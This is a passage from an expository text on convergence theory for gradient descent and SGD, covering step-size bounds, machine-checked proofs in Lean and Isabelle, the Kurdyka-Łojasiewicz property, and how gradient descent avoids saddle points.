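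This is slightly weaker than convergence of the gradient to zero, because the gradient might keep growing again between the times when it is small. Weissmann proves that this cannot happen for exact gradients with shrinking steps. While the gradient is longer than δ, the distance travelled, Σα_k‖∇f(w_k)‖, is at most 1/δ times the corresponding part of the finite sum above. The tail of that sum goes to zero, so the parameters eventually barely move while the gradient is that long, and the gradient of an L-smooth function cannot change much over a short distance. In SGD, noise also moves the parameters, and Weissmann's theorem for SGD gives only the weaker conclusion.

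If the loss is strongly convex, the progress at each step is at least a fixed multiple of α_k Z_k, so the same theorem also shows that Σα_k Z_k is finite. Because Σα_k is infinite, the limit of Z_k must be zero, and the iterates converge to the unique minimum. *Extensions of Robbins-Siegmund Theorem with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers error terms that shrink too slowly for the original theorem, in cases where only the squares of the B's have a finite sum.

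The theorem gives no speed. According to *A Quantitative Robbins-Siegmund Theorem* (2024), no general rate is possible, because the result contains Doob's theorem as a special case and convergence can be arbitrarily slow. Rates require a different calculation, which averages the SGD inequality over all runs and adds it up, much as in the exact case. With noise of mean square at most c and step sizes of at most 1/L, Weissmann obtains

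min E‖∇f(w_k)‖² ≤ 2(f₀ − f*)/Σα_k + cL·Σα_k²/Σα_k

where the sums run over the steps taken so far. For step sizes of 1/(L√(k + 1)) the right side shrinks like log K/√K, compared with 1/K for exact gradients. These step sizes violate the Robbins-Monro condition on the squares, which shows that the condition is not needed for every kind of convergence. What matters here is only that Σα_k² grows more slowly than Σα_k.

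### What a constant step size gives

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) note that convergence proofs for SGD with vanishing steps typically assume the Robbins-Monro conditions, while people who train models use a wider range of step sizes. The simplest choice outside the conditions is a constant. With α_k = α at every step, the bound becomes

2(f₀ − f*)/(αK) + cLα

The left term goes to zero as K grows, but cLα stays constant. With the earlier numbers, L = 10, α = 0.1 and f₀ − f* = 5, and noise with c = 1, the bound after a thousand steps is 0.1 + 1 = 1.1, and further training cannot bring it below 1.

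This floor comes from the algorithm rather than the proof. On the loss 5w² with α = 0.1, an exact gradient step takes any w to the minimum at 0. If the gradient has added noise ξ with mean 0 and variance 1, the step takes w to −0.1ξ, where the gradient is −ξ. The expected squared gradient is therefore exactly 1 after every step, and w keeps scattering around the minimum.

A smaller step size lowers the floor but slows the approach to it. With α = 0.01, the bound after 1000 steps is 1 + 0.1, the same total as before. After 100,000 steps it is 0.11, while for α = 0.1 it is still just above 1. Someone who knows in advance how long training will last can choose α to balance the two terms. The best constant step size for reaching a bound of 0.1 is 0.005, which takes 40,000 steps, compared with 1000 for exact gradients. SGD can still require less computation overall, because on a data set with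 millions of examples each step can take far less than a fortieth of the computation of an exact gradient step.

### Checked theorems for exact gradients

*First-Order Methods for Smooth Convex Optimization in Isabelle/HOL* (Lyu, 2026) contains a machine-checked proof of the bound 2(f₀ − f*)/(ηK). The library is mainly about convex losses, but it keeps the argument from smoothness separate from the argument from convexity. One of its lemmas therefore assumes only the inequality of the descent lemma, a positive step size of at most 1/L and a lower bound on the final loss. Under these assumptions, one of the first K iterates has a squared gradient below the bound. Bryant and colleagues had already verified a result of this type in Isabelle.

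The lemma assumes the inequality directly, whereas a textbook would start from L-smoothness. Lyu uses a mean-value argument in a connecting lemma to derive the inequality from L-smoothness, and lists a sharper derivation, by integration along the line as above, as future work. A user with an L-smooth loss should therefore check the constant in the connecting lemma before choosing a step size.

Lyu's main results concern projected gradient descent, which moves the parameters to the nearest point of a closed convex set after each gradient step, for instance to keep them from becoming negative. For smooth convex losses, the gap between the loss and its minimum after K steps shrinks like 1/K, and for strongly convex ones it shrinks geometrically. The worked examples minimize one-dimensional quadratics over the whole line, a half-line and an interval.

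In Lean, the corresponding library is Optlib. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Formalization of Complexity Analysis of the First-order Algorithms for Convex Optimization*, verified convergence rates for four methods on convex losses. With gradient descent, the gap between the loss and its minimum shrinks like 1/K, where K is the number of steps. With the subgradient method, which handles convex functions with kinks, the rate is 1/√K. The proximal gradient method splits the loss into a smooth part and a part that may have kinks, and handles the second part by solving a small minimisation problem at each step. Its rate is 1/K, and Nesterov's accelerated version improves this to 1/K².

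Li and colleagues had to define the gradient and prove its basic properties, which textbooks take for granted, before they could write down the update rule. Mathlib represented the derivative as a linear map, which takes a direction and returns a slope, and one cannot subtract a map from a list of parameters. They therefore defined the gradient as the vector that corresponds to this map. Their theorems hold in any Hilbert space, including infinite-dimensional ones, but involve no randomness.

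All these theorems assume that the user knows L, but nobody knows it for a neural network. Line search is the classical way to avoid needing L. The program tries a step and checks whether the loss has fallen by at least a set fraction of the decrease predicted from the slope at the starting point. This test is called the Armijo condition. If the step fails, the program multiplies the step size by some factor below 1 and tries again. Zhang and Shum (2026), in *Formalization of Line Search Methods by Lean*, proved that this loop always finds a suitable step along a descent direction.

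They also proved Zoutendijk's theorem, which needs the Wolfe conditions. These add to the Armijo condition a requirement that the slope has flattened sufficiently by the end of the step, and this excludes steps that are too short. For an L-smooth loss with a lower bound, the theorem gives

Σ cos²θ_k ‖∇f(w_k)‖² < ∞

where θ_k is the angle between the chosen direction and the direction of steepest descent. Gradient descent has cos θ_k = 1, so its gradient tends to zero. The theorem also covers methods that move in other directions, as long as these stay clear of a right angle to the gradient. It does not assume convexity.

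The paper describes mistakes in its earlier versions, which is unusual. One version took as axioms that ‖x‖² equals ⟨x, x⟩ and that the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality holds. Both are true for ordinary Euclidean length, but Mathlib's default length for a list of numbers is the largest absolute value among its entries. The vector (1, 1) then has length 1, but its inner product with itself is 2, so both axioms were false. Another version required the gradient to satisfy the Lipschitz inequality for every positive L, which only a constant gradient does. A third mistake was to assume that the loss along a descent direction falls below its tangent line, which is impossible for a convex function.

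Zhang and Shum repaired these errors by defining Euclidean length explicitly, proving the two facts, fixing a single L and putting the remaining assumptions into the statements of the theorems. The runnable version of their loop still receives the result of the Armijo test from outside, because Lean has no procedure for deciding whether one real number is at most another. The proof assumes that this result is correct.

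### Checked theorems with randomness

Proofs about SGD need calculus and probability theory, especially conditional expectation, which is the average given what has happened so far. IBM researchers produced the oldest major result of this type when they built the FormalML library in Rocq and used it to prove Aryeh Dvoretzky's theorem from the 1950s. The theorem covers a process in which each step, without noise, would bring the current value closer to a fixed target, up to small errors. If the noise averages to zero and its variances have a finite sum, the process converges to the target with probability one. Special cases include Robbins and Monro's original method for finding where a function crosses a given level and the Kiefer-Wolfowitz method for finding a function's maximum from noisy measurements of its values.

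Dvoretzky's theorem shares its main limitation with the perceptron proof, since it needs a target that every step approaches. Mark Chevallier, who formalised it in Isabelle in 2024, proposed to derive the convergence of Q-learning from it. Q-learning is a method of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by acting in an environment. It keeps a table of estimates q(s, a) of the total future reward after taking action a in state s. When the action brings reward r and leads to state s′, it updates the entry by

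q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + α[r + γ·max_b q(s′, b) − q(s, a)]

where γ < 1 discounts later rewards. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* points out a gap in the plan. An entry changes only when the program visits it, so one must first prove that the step sizes used at each entry add up to infinity. That is true under moderate assumptions, but hard to formalise.

Shangtong Zhang, who wrote that paper, used a different approach in Lean and proved that both Q-learning and linear temporal-difference learning converge with probability one. The latter estimates the future reward from each state as a weighted sum of the state's features. A history of faulty proofs motivated Zhang. For example, a major result in a 2012 peer-reviewed paper on a related method turned out to be entirely wrong, and the first edition of a standard textbook had a serious gap.

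The difficulty is that the samples are not independent. Each state depends on the one before, so an update is not unbiased given the past. The proof therefore looks at the estimates only at widely spaced times. Between two such times the sequence of states nearly forgets where it started, and the combined update splits into three parts: a step towards the target, noise that averages to zero, and a remainder about as small as the square of the combined step size. The squared distance to the target, measured in a suitable way, then satisfies

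E_k[Z_{k+1}] ≤ (1 − T_k)Z_k + C·T_k²

where T_k is proportional to the combined step size and C is a constant. This is the form that strongly convex losses produce, and a special case of the Robbins-Siegmund theorem, which Zhang also proved in Lean, gives Z_k → 0.

The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, a fixed rule for choosing actions, and an environment in which every state-action pair can eventually be reached from every other, with no fixed period. The step size at step t must be 1/(t + 2)^ν, with ν between 2/3 and 1. Zhang calls this range an artefact of the proof, and for independent samples any step sizes that satisfy the Robbins-Monro conditions are enough. It took about 1000 lines, a tenth of the project, to formalize one formula for the average of a future update given the present state, which a person would write down without comment.

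Neither algorithm is gradient descent on a loss. For SGD itself, the ArtificialTheorems repository contains a Lean proof of "the classical result" on its convergence and a proof of the Robbins-Siegmund theorem. The pseudonymous GasStationManager (2026) announced the convergence proof in January 2026, in *Theorem Proving for Machine Learning*, as work done with AI assistance. *ProofLoom* has since automated this approach for research-level algorithms. The announcement specifies neither the class of losses nor the exact form of convergence, so anyone who wants to use the theorem has to read its formal statement.

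A result from September 2026 goes further than convergence and settles how fast SGD can converge in a demanding sense. People often stop training when the results look good, and a bound for step 10,000 does not cover someone who chose to stop there because of what they saw. They need a bound that holds at all steps simultaneously with, say, 95% probability. Li, Chen and Wang (2026), in *The Exact Time-Uniform Rate Frontier for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, asked when the gap f(w_n) − f* can stay below a constant times h(n)/√n in this sense, for a slowly growing function h. They considered smooth convex losses and unbiased noise whose large values are about as rare as those of a normal distribution. The answer is that a suitable schedule of step sizes exists exactly when

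Σ_j 1/h(2^j)² < ∞

So h(n) = √(log n) narrowly fails, because the sum then behaves like Σ1/j, which diverges, while any slightly higher power of log n succeeds. The condition restates the old one on squared step sizes, because the successful schedule keeps the step size constant from step 2^j to step 2^{j+1}, and the squared steps in that stretch add up to a constant times 1/h(2^j)². A Lean supplement checks the paper's targeted results.

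### Which results cover non-convex losses

| Work | Main assumptions | Conclusion | Non-convex losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu, gradient descent (Isabelle) | descent inequality, η ≤ 1/L, lower bound on the loss | smallest squared gradient at most 2(f₀ − f*)/(ηK) | yes |
| Lyu, projected gradient descent (Isabelle) | smooth convex loss, closed convex set | gap shrinks like 1/K, geometrically if strongly convex | no |
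| Li and colleagues, Optlib (Lean) | convex loss, exact gradients or subgradients | gap shrinks like 1/√K, 1/K or 1/K², depending on the method | no |
| Zhang and Shum, line search (Lean) | L-smooth loss with a lower bound, Wolfe conditions | Zoutendijk's sum is finite | yes |
| FormalML, Dvoretzky's theorem (Rocq) | fixed target, noise variances with a finite sum | convergence to the target with probability one | only with such a target |
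| *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Lean) | finite environment, fixed rule for actions, step sizes as above | Q-learning and linear temporal-difference learning converge with probability one | does not minimise a loss |
| GasStationManager, ArtificialTheorems (Lean) | not specified in the announcement | convergence of SGD | not specified |
| Li, Chen and Wang (Lean supplement) | smooth convex loss, unbiased noise with rare large values | exact limit on rates that hold at all steps simultaneously | no |

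The results that clearly cover non-convex losses all use exact gradients. Besides those in the table, a later extension of Optlib covers some non-convex losses that have the Kurdyka-Łojasiewicz property. The theorems that allow random samples mostly rely on convexity or a fixed target, and a multi-layer network generally has neither.

Little mathematics remains to be checked for SGD on a non-convex loss. The paper proof consists of the descent lemma, one average over the sample, the Robbins-Siegmund theorem and a short argument about infinite sums, and Lean already has the hardest of these. Connecting such a theorem to a program can still fail because of incompatible software versions. In the discussion after GasStationManager's announcement, Eric Vergo described a small network, written entirely in Lean, that learns to read handwritten digits with about 93% accuracy. Its three theorems about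 gradients rested on seven axioms, and Vergo thought the convergence proofs in ArtificialTheorems could replace three or four of them. But the network's library required Lean 4.20.1, and ArtificialTheorems required 4.23.0.

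## Proving that training settles at one point

When the gradient tends to zero, the steps of gradient descent do too, but their total length can still be infinite, just as the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without limit. The iterates may diverge to infinity, as they do on the loss e^(−w), or they may keep moving within a bounded region, so that training for longer gives a different network with almost the same loss.

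### A descent that never settles

In 1944, the logician Haskell Curry described a surface on which steepest descent can fail to settle at one point. The surface has height zero on a circle and positive height elsewhere, and a gully outside the circle winds around it infinitely many times as it closes in. A path of steepest descent follows the gully and comes arbitrarily close to every point on the circle without settling at any of them.

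The Mexican hat, which Absil, Mahony and Andrews (2005), in *Convergence of the Iterates of Descent Methods for Analytic Cost Functions*, discuss, has a similar spiral inside the circle. Slides of the same title by Mahony, Absil and Andrews (2004) give its formula. In polar coordinates r and θ, with u short for 1/(1 − r²), it is

f = e^(−u)·[1 − A·sin(θ − u)], where A = 4r⁴/(4r⁴ + (1 − r²)⁴)

inside the unit circle, and 0 on the circle and outside it. This function is L-smooth and never negative, so gradient descent with a small enough step drives its gradient to zero.

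If the parameters start at a point where θ = u and move continuously in the direction −∇f, this choice of A keeps them on the curve θ = u. As r approaches 1, u grows without limit, so the path circles forever. The loss along the path is e^(−θ), so each turn divides it by about 535. *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (2026) notes that gradient descent with discrete steps can also trace a path of infinite length on the hat.

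Nobody would notice this on a computer, because the angle grows only like the logarithm of the training time. Ten turns would take about 10²⁷ units of time. Mahony and colleagues say that descent methods converge to single points in practice and that counterexamples are very rare. But a proof has to exclude them, which requires a further assumption about the loss.

Convexity is enough to make gradient descent with a step size of at most 1/L settle at one point, because no step takes the parameters further from any minimum. Some methods need more. *Curiosities and counterexamples in smooth convex optimization* (2020) constructs a smooth convex function of two variables on which gradient descent with exact line search, which always goes to the lowest point along its line, stays bounded but never converges.

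### The Kurdyka-Łojasiewicz property

Near the rim of the hat, the gradient on the spiral is about as long as the remaining loss. If it were proportional to a slightly smaller power of the loss, such as the 0.99th, the path would have finite length. The Łojasiewicz inequality requires this at a stationary point w*. For some c > 0 and some exponent β < 1, all points w near w* must satisfy

‖∇f(w)‖ ≥ c·|f(w) − f(w*)|^β

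Take f(x) = x⁴ with its minimum at 0. The slope has size 4|x|³, and |x|³ is the loss to the power ¾, so the inequality holds with c = 4 and β = ¾. For x² the exponent is ½, and for x⁶ it is 5/6. The flatter the minimum, the closer the exponent comes to 1. (The Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality, used for wide networks, is the case β = ½ with the loss measured from its global minimum.)

Some functions are too flat for any exponent below 1. An example is e^(−1/x²), with the value 0 at x = 0. The Kurdyka-Łojasiewicz (KL) property covers it by replacing the power with a more general function φ, which must be continuous, increasing and concave, with φ(0) = 0 and a continuous derivative away from 0. The loss f has the KL property at w* if some such φ satisfies

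φ′(f(w) − f(w*))·‖∇f(w)‖ ≥ 1

for all w near w* whose loss is slightly above f(w*). By the chain rule, the left side is the length of the gradient of φ(f(w) − f(w*)). In other words, one can relabel the heights of the landscape so that its slope never drops below 1 on the way down to w*. For x⁴ the relabelling is φ(s) = s^(1/4), which turns the loss into |x|. For e^(−1/x²) it is φ(s) = 1/√(log(1/s)), which also gives |x|.

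### Why the path has finite length

If the parameters again move continuously with velocity −∇f(w), the relabelled loss changes at the rate −φ′·‖∇f(w)‖², which is at most −‖∇f(w)‖ by the KL inequality. Since ‖∇f(w)‖ is the speed, the relabelled loss falls by at least the distance travelled. It cannot fall below zero, so the remaining path is no longer than φ(f(w) − f(w*)). For x⁴ and a start at x = ½, this bound is ½, which equals the distance to the minimum.

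Attouch, Bolte and Svaiter (2010), in *Convergence of descent methods for semi-algebraic and tame problems*, proved the corresponding theorem for algorithms that take separate steps. Write d_k for the length of the step from w_k to w_{k+1}. The theorem covers any method that meets three conditions for some positive constants a and b:

1. Sufficient decrease: f(w_{k+1}) ≤ f(w_k) − a·d_k².
2. Relative error: ‖∇f(w_{k+1})‖ ≤ b·d_k. (At a kink, some generalised gradient must satisfy this.)
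3. Continuity: some subsequence of the iterates converges to a point w*, and the loss along it converges to f(w*).

If f has the KL property at w*, the whole sequence of iterates converges to w*, the total length of the steps is finite, and w* is a stationary point.

By the descent lemma, gradient descent on an L-smooth loss with step size η < 2/L meets the decrease condition with a = 1/η − L/2. It meets the error condition with b = 1/η + L, because ‖∇f(w_k)‖ equals d_k/η and the gradient changes by at most L·d_k during the step. The continuity condition holds if the iterates stay bounded, since every bounded sequence has a convergent subsequence.

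For the proof, write F_k for f(w_k) − f(w*). Because φ is concave, φ(F_k) − φ(F_{k+1}) is at least φ′(F_k) times the decrease in the loss, which is at least a·d_k². The KL inequality and the error condition give φ′(F_k) ≥ 1/(b·d_{k−1}). Together,

d_k² ≤ d_{k−1}·(b/a)·[φ(F_k) − φ(F_{k+1})]

Taking square roots and using 2√(xy) ≤ x + y gives

2d_k ≤ d_{k−1} + (b/a)·[φ(F_k) − φ(F_{k+1})]

When one adds this up over all k ≥ 1, the φ terms cancel except at the ends, and one copy of each d_k on the left absorbs the d_{k−1} terms on the right. What remains is

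d₁ + d₂ + … ≤ d₀ + (b/a)·φ(F₁)

With step size η = 1/L, the ratio b/a is 4. For x⁴ on the interval from −1 to 1, L is 12. Starting from x = 0.5, the first step moves to about 0.458. The bound on the length of the remaining path is 1.875, about four times the true length.

The KL inequality holds only in a neighbourhood of w*, so the proof must also show that the iterates stay in it. The continuity condition ensures that they return close to w* infinitely often, each time with a smaller loss. At one of these returns, the bound on the length of their remaining path is less than their distance to the edge of the neighbourhood, so they cannot leave it.

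An algorithm that starts close to a local minimum may still converge far from it, because one long step can jump into a deeper valley. Attouch and colleagues add a fourth condition to exclude this. Absil and colleagues overlooked the possibility in one proposition of their published paper, and a proof assistant would not have accepted their argument. An erratum on their web page credits Quentin Rebjock with finding the error and offers two repairs, which are to assume that the minimum is global or that the steps shrink to zero near it.

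### Which losses have the property

Stanisław Łojasiewicz proved the inequality for analytic functions in the 1960s. He applied it to gradient paths in 1984, in a French paper for an Italian workshop. According to Mahony and colleagues, few people noticed the paper at first. Absil and colleagues extended the result to numerical descent methods. Sigmoid, tanh and softplus (a smooth version of ReLU) are analytic, and so are sums, products and compositions of analytic functions. In *Convergence of stochastic gradient descent schemes for Lojasiewicz-landscapes* (2021), Dereich and Kassing proved that networks built from such activations have an analytic loss if the data are bounded, as any finite training set is.

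ReLU has a kink, so it needs a different argument, based on semi-algebraic sets. A set is semi-algebraic if it can be described by finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities, and a function is semi-algebraic if its graph is. ReLU qualifies because its graph consists of the points with y = 0 and x ≤ 0 and those with y = x and x ≥ 0. The argument extends to a whole network because composing two semi-algebraic functions gives another. A pair (x, z) lies on the graph of the composition if there is a y such that (x, y) lies on the first graph and (y, z) on the second. The graph is therefore the projection onto x and z of the set of triples (x, y, z) that meet both conditions. That set is semi-algebraic, and the Tarski-Seidenberg theorem shows that its projection is too. So the loss of a ReLU network with squared error is semi-algebraic.

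Polynomial equations and inequalities cannot describe the graph of the exponential function, which appears in tanh and cross-entropy. An o-minimal structure is a larger family of sets that contains the semi-algebraic sets and keeps two of their useful properties. The family is closed under unions, intersections, complements, products and projections, and each subset of the line in it is a finite union of points and intervals. A function is definable, or tame, if its graph belongs to such a family. Sine on the whole line is not definable, because its zeros are infinitely many separate points.

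Alex Wilkie proved in 1996 that some o-minimal structure contains the exponential function. That structure also contains the logarithm, whose graph is the same curve with the axes swapped, and tanh, a quotient of exponentials. Krzysztof Kurdyka proved in 1998 that differentiable definable functions have the KL property. For functions with kinks, *Majorization-minimization procedures and convergence of SQP methods for semi-algebraic and tame programs* (2014) cites a 2007 theorem by Jérôme Bolte and colleagues. The loss of a network built from ReLU, tanh, exponentials and logarithms therefore has the KL property. This short argument relies on two deep theorems, Wilkie's to show that the loss is definable and the 2007 theorem to get the KL inequality despite the kinks.

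| Loss | Analytic | Definable | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU network, squared error | no | yes | yes |
| tanh network, cross-entropy | yes | yes | yes |
| network with sine activations | yes | no | yes |
| e^(−1/x²) | not at 0 | yes | yes |
| Mexican hat | no | no | no |

Gradient descent on a ReLU network can fail to converge even when the loss has the KL property, because a step across a kink can violate the decrease condition. The function |x| has the KL property with φ(s) = s, but gradient descent with step size 0.1 from x = 0.05 jumps between 0.05 and −0.05 forever.

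Shrinking the steps stops this oscillation but may not produce a limit. *Examples of pathological dynamics of the subgradient method for Lipschitz path-differentiable functions* (2020) constructs a KL function, close to the distance from a circle, on which the iterates jump back and forth across the circle. The i-th jump also moves them 1/(i log i) along it. These movements add up to infinity, so the iterates circle forever, although a single lap takes more than 10¹⁰⁰ steps. According to lecture slides from Stanford University, the method does converge on semi-algebraic functions if the iterates stay bounded and the step sizes shrink in proportion to 1/k. This result covers ReLU networks with squared error, as long as each step uses all the data.

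### What Lean has checked

Li, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Formalization of Algorithms for Optimization with Block Structures*, added the KL property to Optlib, the Lean library for convex optimisation. Their main theorem about it concerns block coordinate descent, which splits the parameters into two blocks x and y and updates them in turn. The objective has the form

p(x) + q(y) + H(x, y)

where p and q may have kinks. Each update takes a gradient step on H and then a proximal step, the small minimisation problem that also appears in Optlib's convex methods, on p or q. The theorem concludes that the path has finite length and that the iterates converge to a stationary point. If p and q are zero and H depends only on x, the method is ordinary gradient descent, so the theorem also covers that.

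The theorem assumes that H has an ℓ-Lipschitz gradient, that p, q and the whole objective are bounded below, and that the objective is a KL function. It also assumes that the step size is fixed below 1/ℓ and that the iterates stay bounded. Li, Bai and colleagues proved the KL property only at non-stationary points, which is the easy case because the gradient stays away from zero nearby. They also proved that a single φ works for a whole compact set of KL points with equal loss. The convergence proof needs this because the limit is not known in advance.

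The paper's prose and its Lean code differ on which quantity falls at each step and by how much. In the prose, H falls by at least (γ − 1)ℓ times the squared step length, where the step size is 1/(γℓ). In the Lean theorem, the whole objective falls by at least half that amount. The Lean version is correct, because H alone can rise when p or q pulls the parameters away from H's minimum.

The theorem applies to a particular network only once someone has proved that the network's loss is a KL function. Li, Bai and colleagues did not prove this for any class of functions, though a later project may have. For a ReLU network with squared error, the proof requires the Tarski-Seidenberg theorem and the gradient inequality for semi-algebraic functions. Cyril Cohen and Assia Mahboubi verified a logical form of the Tarski-Seidenberg theorem in Coq in 2012, but a Lean user would have to translate it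 or prove it again. For a tanh network, the proof requires Łojasiewicz's inequality for analytic functions of many variables, which is usually proved using the geometry of analytic sets. For a ReLU network with cross-entropy, it requires Wilkie's theorem and the KL theorem for nonsmooth definable functions. The 2025 formalisation includes none of this mathematics, which is much harder than the convergence proof that uses it.

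### Convergence with random samples

SGD violates the decrease condition, since a single step can raise the loss. Its path also need not have finite length. With step sizes of 1/k and noise of constant size, the step lengths sum to infinity, and the iterates can converge only because the random movements largely cancel. Dereich and Kassing therefore bound movement due to the true gradient separately from movement due to noise.

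The first step is to prove that in every run that stays bounded, the loss converges and the gradient tends to zero, with probability one. This is stronger than proving that the gradient gets close to zero infinitely often. If the stationary points are isolated, the iterates must also converge. If they did not, some coordinate would keep moving back and forth between two values in ever smaller steps, and every value in between would belong to a stationary point. But networks with more parameters than training examples usually have surfaces of parameter values that fit the data perfectly, so this argument does not apply to them.

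For such losses, Dereich and Kassing use the Łojasiewicz inequality to prove that bounded runs converge to a single stationary point, which may be a saddle. Their proof assumes that the step sizes shrink like 1/k^s, with s above 2/3 and at most 1, and that the noise stays bounded. Networks with analytic activations and bounded data qualify.

The standard result for SGD on functions with kinks is a theorem about tame functions by Damek Davis and colleagues. *Stochastic Gradient Descent Revisited* (Louzi, 2025) summarizes it as follows: if the iterates stay bounded, the loss converges and the gradient vanishes. The theorem does not guarantee that the iterates settle at one point.

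Under a strong assumption, the Łojasiewicz exponent also determines how fast SGD converges. *Convergence rate of stochastic gradient descent under Łojasiewicz conditions* (Węgrzyn, 2026) assumes that the inequality holds at every point, with the loss measured from its global minimum. This excludes saddles and poor local minima, which network losses generally have. For noise of constant variance and β = ½, the gap between the loss and its minimum can shrink almost as fast as 1/k. For β = ¾, as with x⁴, the best step sizes shrink like 1/k^(3/4), and the gap shrinks almost as fast as 1/√k. For exponents above ½, the theorem also requires the iterates to stay in a compact set.

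### The assumption that the parameters stay bounded

Most of these theorems, including the one in Lean, assume bounded iterates. Louzi objects that relying on such a theorem requires knowing how likely a run is to stay bounded, and proves without this assumption that the loss converges and the gradient tends to zero. Convergence to a point still requires further assumptions, because on a loss like log(1 + e^(−w)) the parameters go to infinity. Louzi proves that the iterates stay bounded if the loss tends to infinity in every direction.

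The loss of a ReLU network does not do so, because one can multiply the weights and bias going into a unit by 1000 and divide the weights going out by 1000 without changing the network's outputs. Adding a multiple of ‖w‖² to the loss, a common practice called weight decay, removes this problem. But Louzi also assumes a limit on how fast the gradient changes over the whole parameter space, and multi-layer networks violate this assumption. Even the two-weight loss (uv − 1)² has curvature 2v² in the direction of u, which has no upper bound. *Gradient Descent in the Absence of Global Lipschitz Continuity of the Gradients* (Patel and Berahas, 2024) shows that without such a limit or bounded iterates, the loss can diverge under gradient descent with shrinking steps while the gradient stays away from zero.

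An and Lu (2023), in *Convergence of stochastic gradient descent under a local Łojasiewicz condition*, instead prove that training stays in a ball around its starting point. Let α be the smallest value of ‖∇f‖²/f in a ball of radius r around w₀, leaving out points where f is zero. Their main condition, which they take from Sourav Chatterjee's work on gradient descent, is

4f(w₀) < r²α

This is the length bound in another form. Within the ball, the KL inequality holds with φ(s) = 2√(s/α), and the condition means that φ(f(w₀)) < r, so a continuous path would end before reaching the edge.

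The proof for SGD also requires that the noise shrinks with the loss and that the loss stays above some positive value near the edge of the ball. If the starting loss is small enough, SGD with a small constant step size then stays in the ball and converges to a point with zero loss, with probability as close to 1 as desired. The condition can hold for networks of ordinary width, but the known cases need at least as many input coordinates as training examples. MNIST does not meet this requirement, because it has 60,000 training images of only 784 pixels each.

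## Proving that the point is a local minimum

Even when gradient descent converges to a single stationary point, that point may be a saddle. The Hessian, the symmetric matrix of the loss's second derivatives, can often distinguish saddles from local minima. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures of the loss in a set of perpendicular directions. If they are all positive at a stationary point, the point is a local minimum. If at least one is negative, the loss decreases in that direction and the point is called a strict saddle. This definition also includes many local maxima, which training should avoid as well. If the smallest eigenvalue is zero, the Hessian alone doesn't determine whether the point is a local minimum.

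### Why almost every start misses a strict saddle

Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers*, illustrate the problem with the loss

f(x, y) = x²/2 + y⁴/4 − y²/2

It has minima at (0, 1) and (0, −1). At the origin the curvature is 1 in the x direction and −1 in the y direction, so the origin is a strict saddle. With η = 0.1, a gradient step is

x ← 0.9x and y ← 1.1y − 0.1y³

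If y starts at exactly 0, it stays there while x shrinks, and the run converges to the saddle. If y starts anywhere between 0 and 1, it grows at every step and approaches 1. The starting points that lead to the saddle form a line, which has area zero, so a random start misses it with probability one.

Starting close to y = 0 still delays the escape from the saddle. From y = 10⁻⁶, the cubic term is negligible at first, and y grows by 10% per step. Leaving the saddle takes about ln(10⁶)/ln(1.1) ≈ 145 steps, and making the starting y ten times smaller adds about 24 more. If x starts at 1, the gradient is shorter than 0.01 from step 44 to step 96, so a program that stops when the gradient is below 0.01 in length would stop near the saddle.

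One step of gradient descent is the map g(w) = w − η∇f(w). Lee and colleagues proved that if f is L-smooth with continuous second derivatives and η < 1/L, then the set of starting points from which gradient descent converges to a given strict saddle has measure zero.

The proof starts near the saddle, where one step multiplies a small deviation in a direction of curvature λ by about 1 − ηλ, which is greater than 1 if λ is negative. The centre-stable manifold theorem, a classical result about applying a map repeatedly, makes this exact. It gives a small ball around the saddle and a smooth surface through the saddle, with at least one dimension fewer than the whole space. Any run that stays in the ball forever lies on the surface. In the example, the surface is the x-axis.

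The rest of the proof traces runs back to their starting points. A run that converges to the saddle stays in the ball from some step k onwards, so w_k lies on the surface, and the start is one of the points that k steps carry onto the surface. To show that these points have measure zero, the proof uses η < 1/L. If g sent two different points u and w to the same place, then

‖u − w‖ = η‖∇f(u) − ∇f(w)‖ ≤ ηL‖u − w‖ < ‖u − w‖

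which is impossible. Each step therefore has an inverse, the inverse is smooth, and smooth maps send sets of measure zero to sets of measure zero. There is one such set for each k, and countably many of them together still have measure zero. A larger step size can break this argument. If part of the loss is a round bowl with curvature exactly 1/η, one step sends that whole region to a single point, and the point might lie on the surface.

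The theorem does not strictly cover the example, because the curvature 3y² − 1 has no upper limit. *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (Panageas and Piliouras, 2016) shows that L only has to bound the curvature in an open convex region that the steps never leave. For η = 0.1, the rectangle |x| < 1, |y| < 1.9 works, since the curvature there stays below 10. The paper also covers saddles that form continuous curves, which are common in networks because of the networks' symmetries.

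*Gradient descent avoids strict saddles with a simple line-search method too* (Musat and Boumal, 2025) removed the need for L. For any loss with continuous second derivatives, gradient descent avoids strict saddles for almost every constant step size, however large. Line search was harder because a tiny change in w can abruptly change the accepted step size and make g discontinuous. The paper therefore modifies the method slightly, so that once the gradient is small, the search starts from the last accepted step size instead of the original one. If the run converges, the step size then eventually stops changing, and the argument for constant steps applies. *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* (Lee and Simchowitz, 2017) extended the original theorem to other methods, including the block coordinate descent that Optlib covers in Lean.

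If the iterates converge and every saddle is strict, a random start leads to a local minimum with probability one. This result does not prove that the iterates converge, as *State-Dependent Lyapunov Analysis of Rank-1 Matrix Factorization* (2026) points out. The start must be random because two hidden units that begin with identical weights receive identical gradients and stay identical. Setting all weights to the same value picks such a start, which belongs to a set of measure zero.

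### Escape times and the use of noise

The theorem does not bound the number of steps, which can be very large. In *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points*, Du, Lee and colleagues (2017) constructed smooth losses in d dimensions on which gradient descent passes d strict saddles in sequence before it reaches a minimum. While it is near one saddle, it moves closer to the surface that leads into the next, so each escape takes longer than the one before. Gradient descent therefore needs a number of steps exponential in d when it starts from a uniformly random point in a cube.

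Suppose every coordinate in the example starts at 0.1. At each step, a coordinate is multiplied by 0.9 until its turn to grow, and by 1.1 after that. Leaving the first saddle takes 24 steps, but the total more than doubles with each further saddle, and leaving thirty saddles takes about 100 billion steps.

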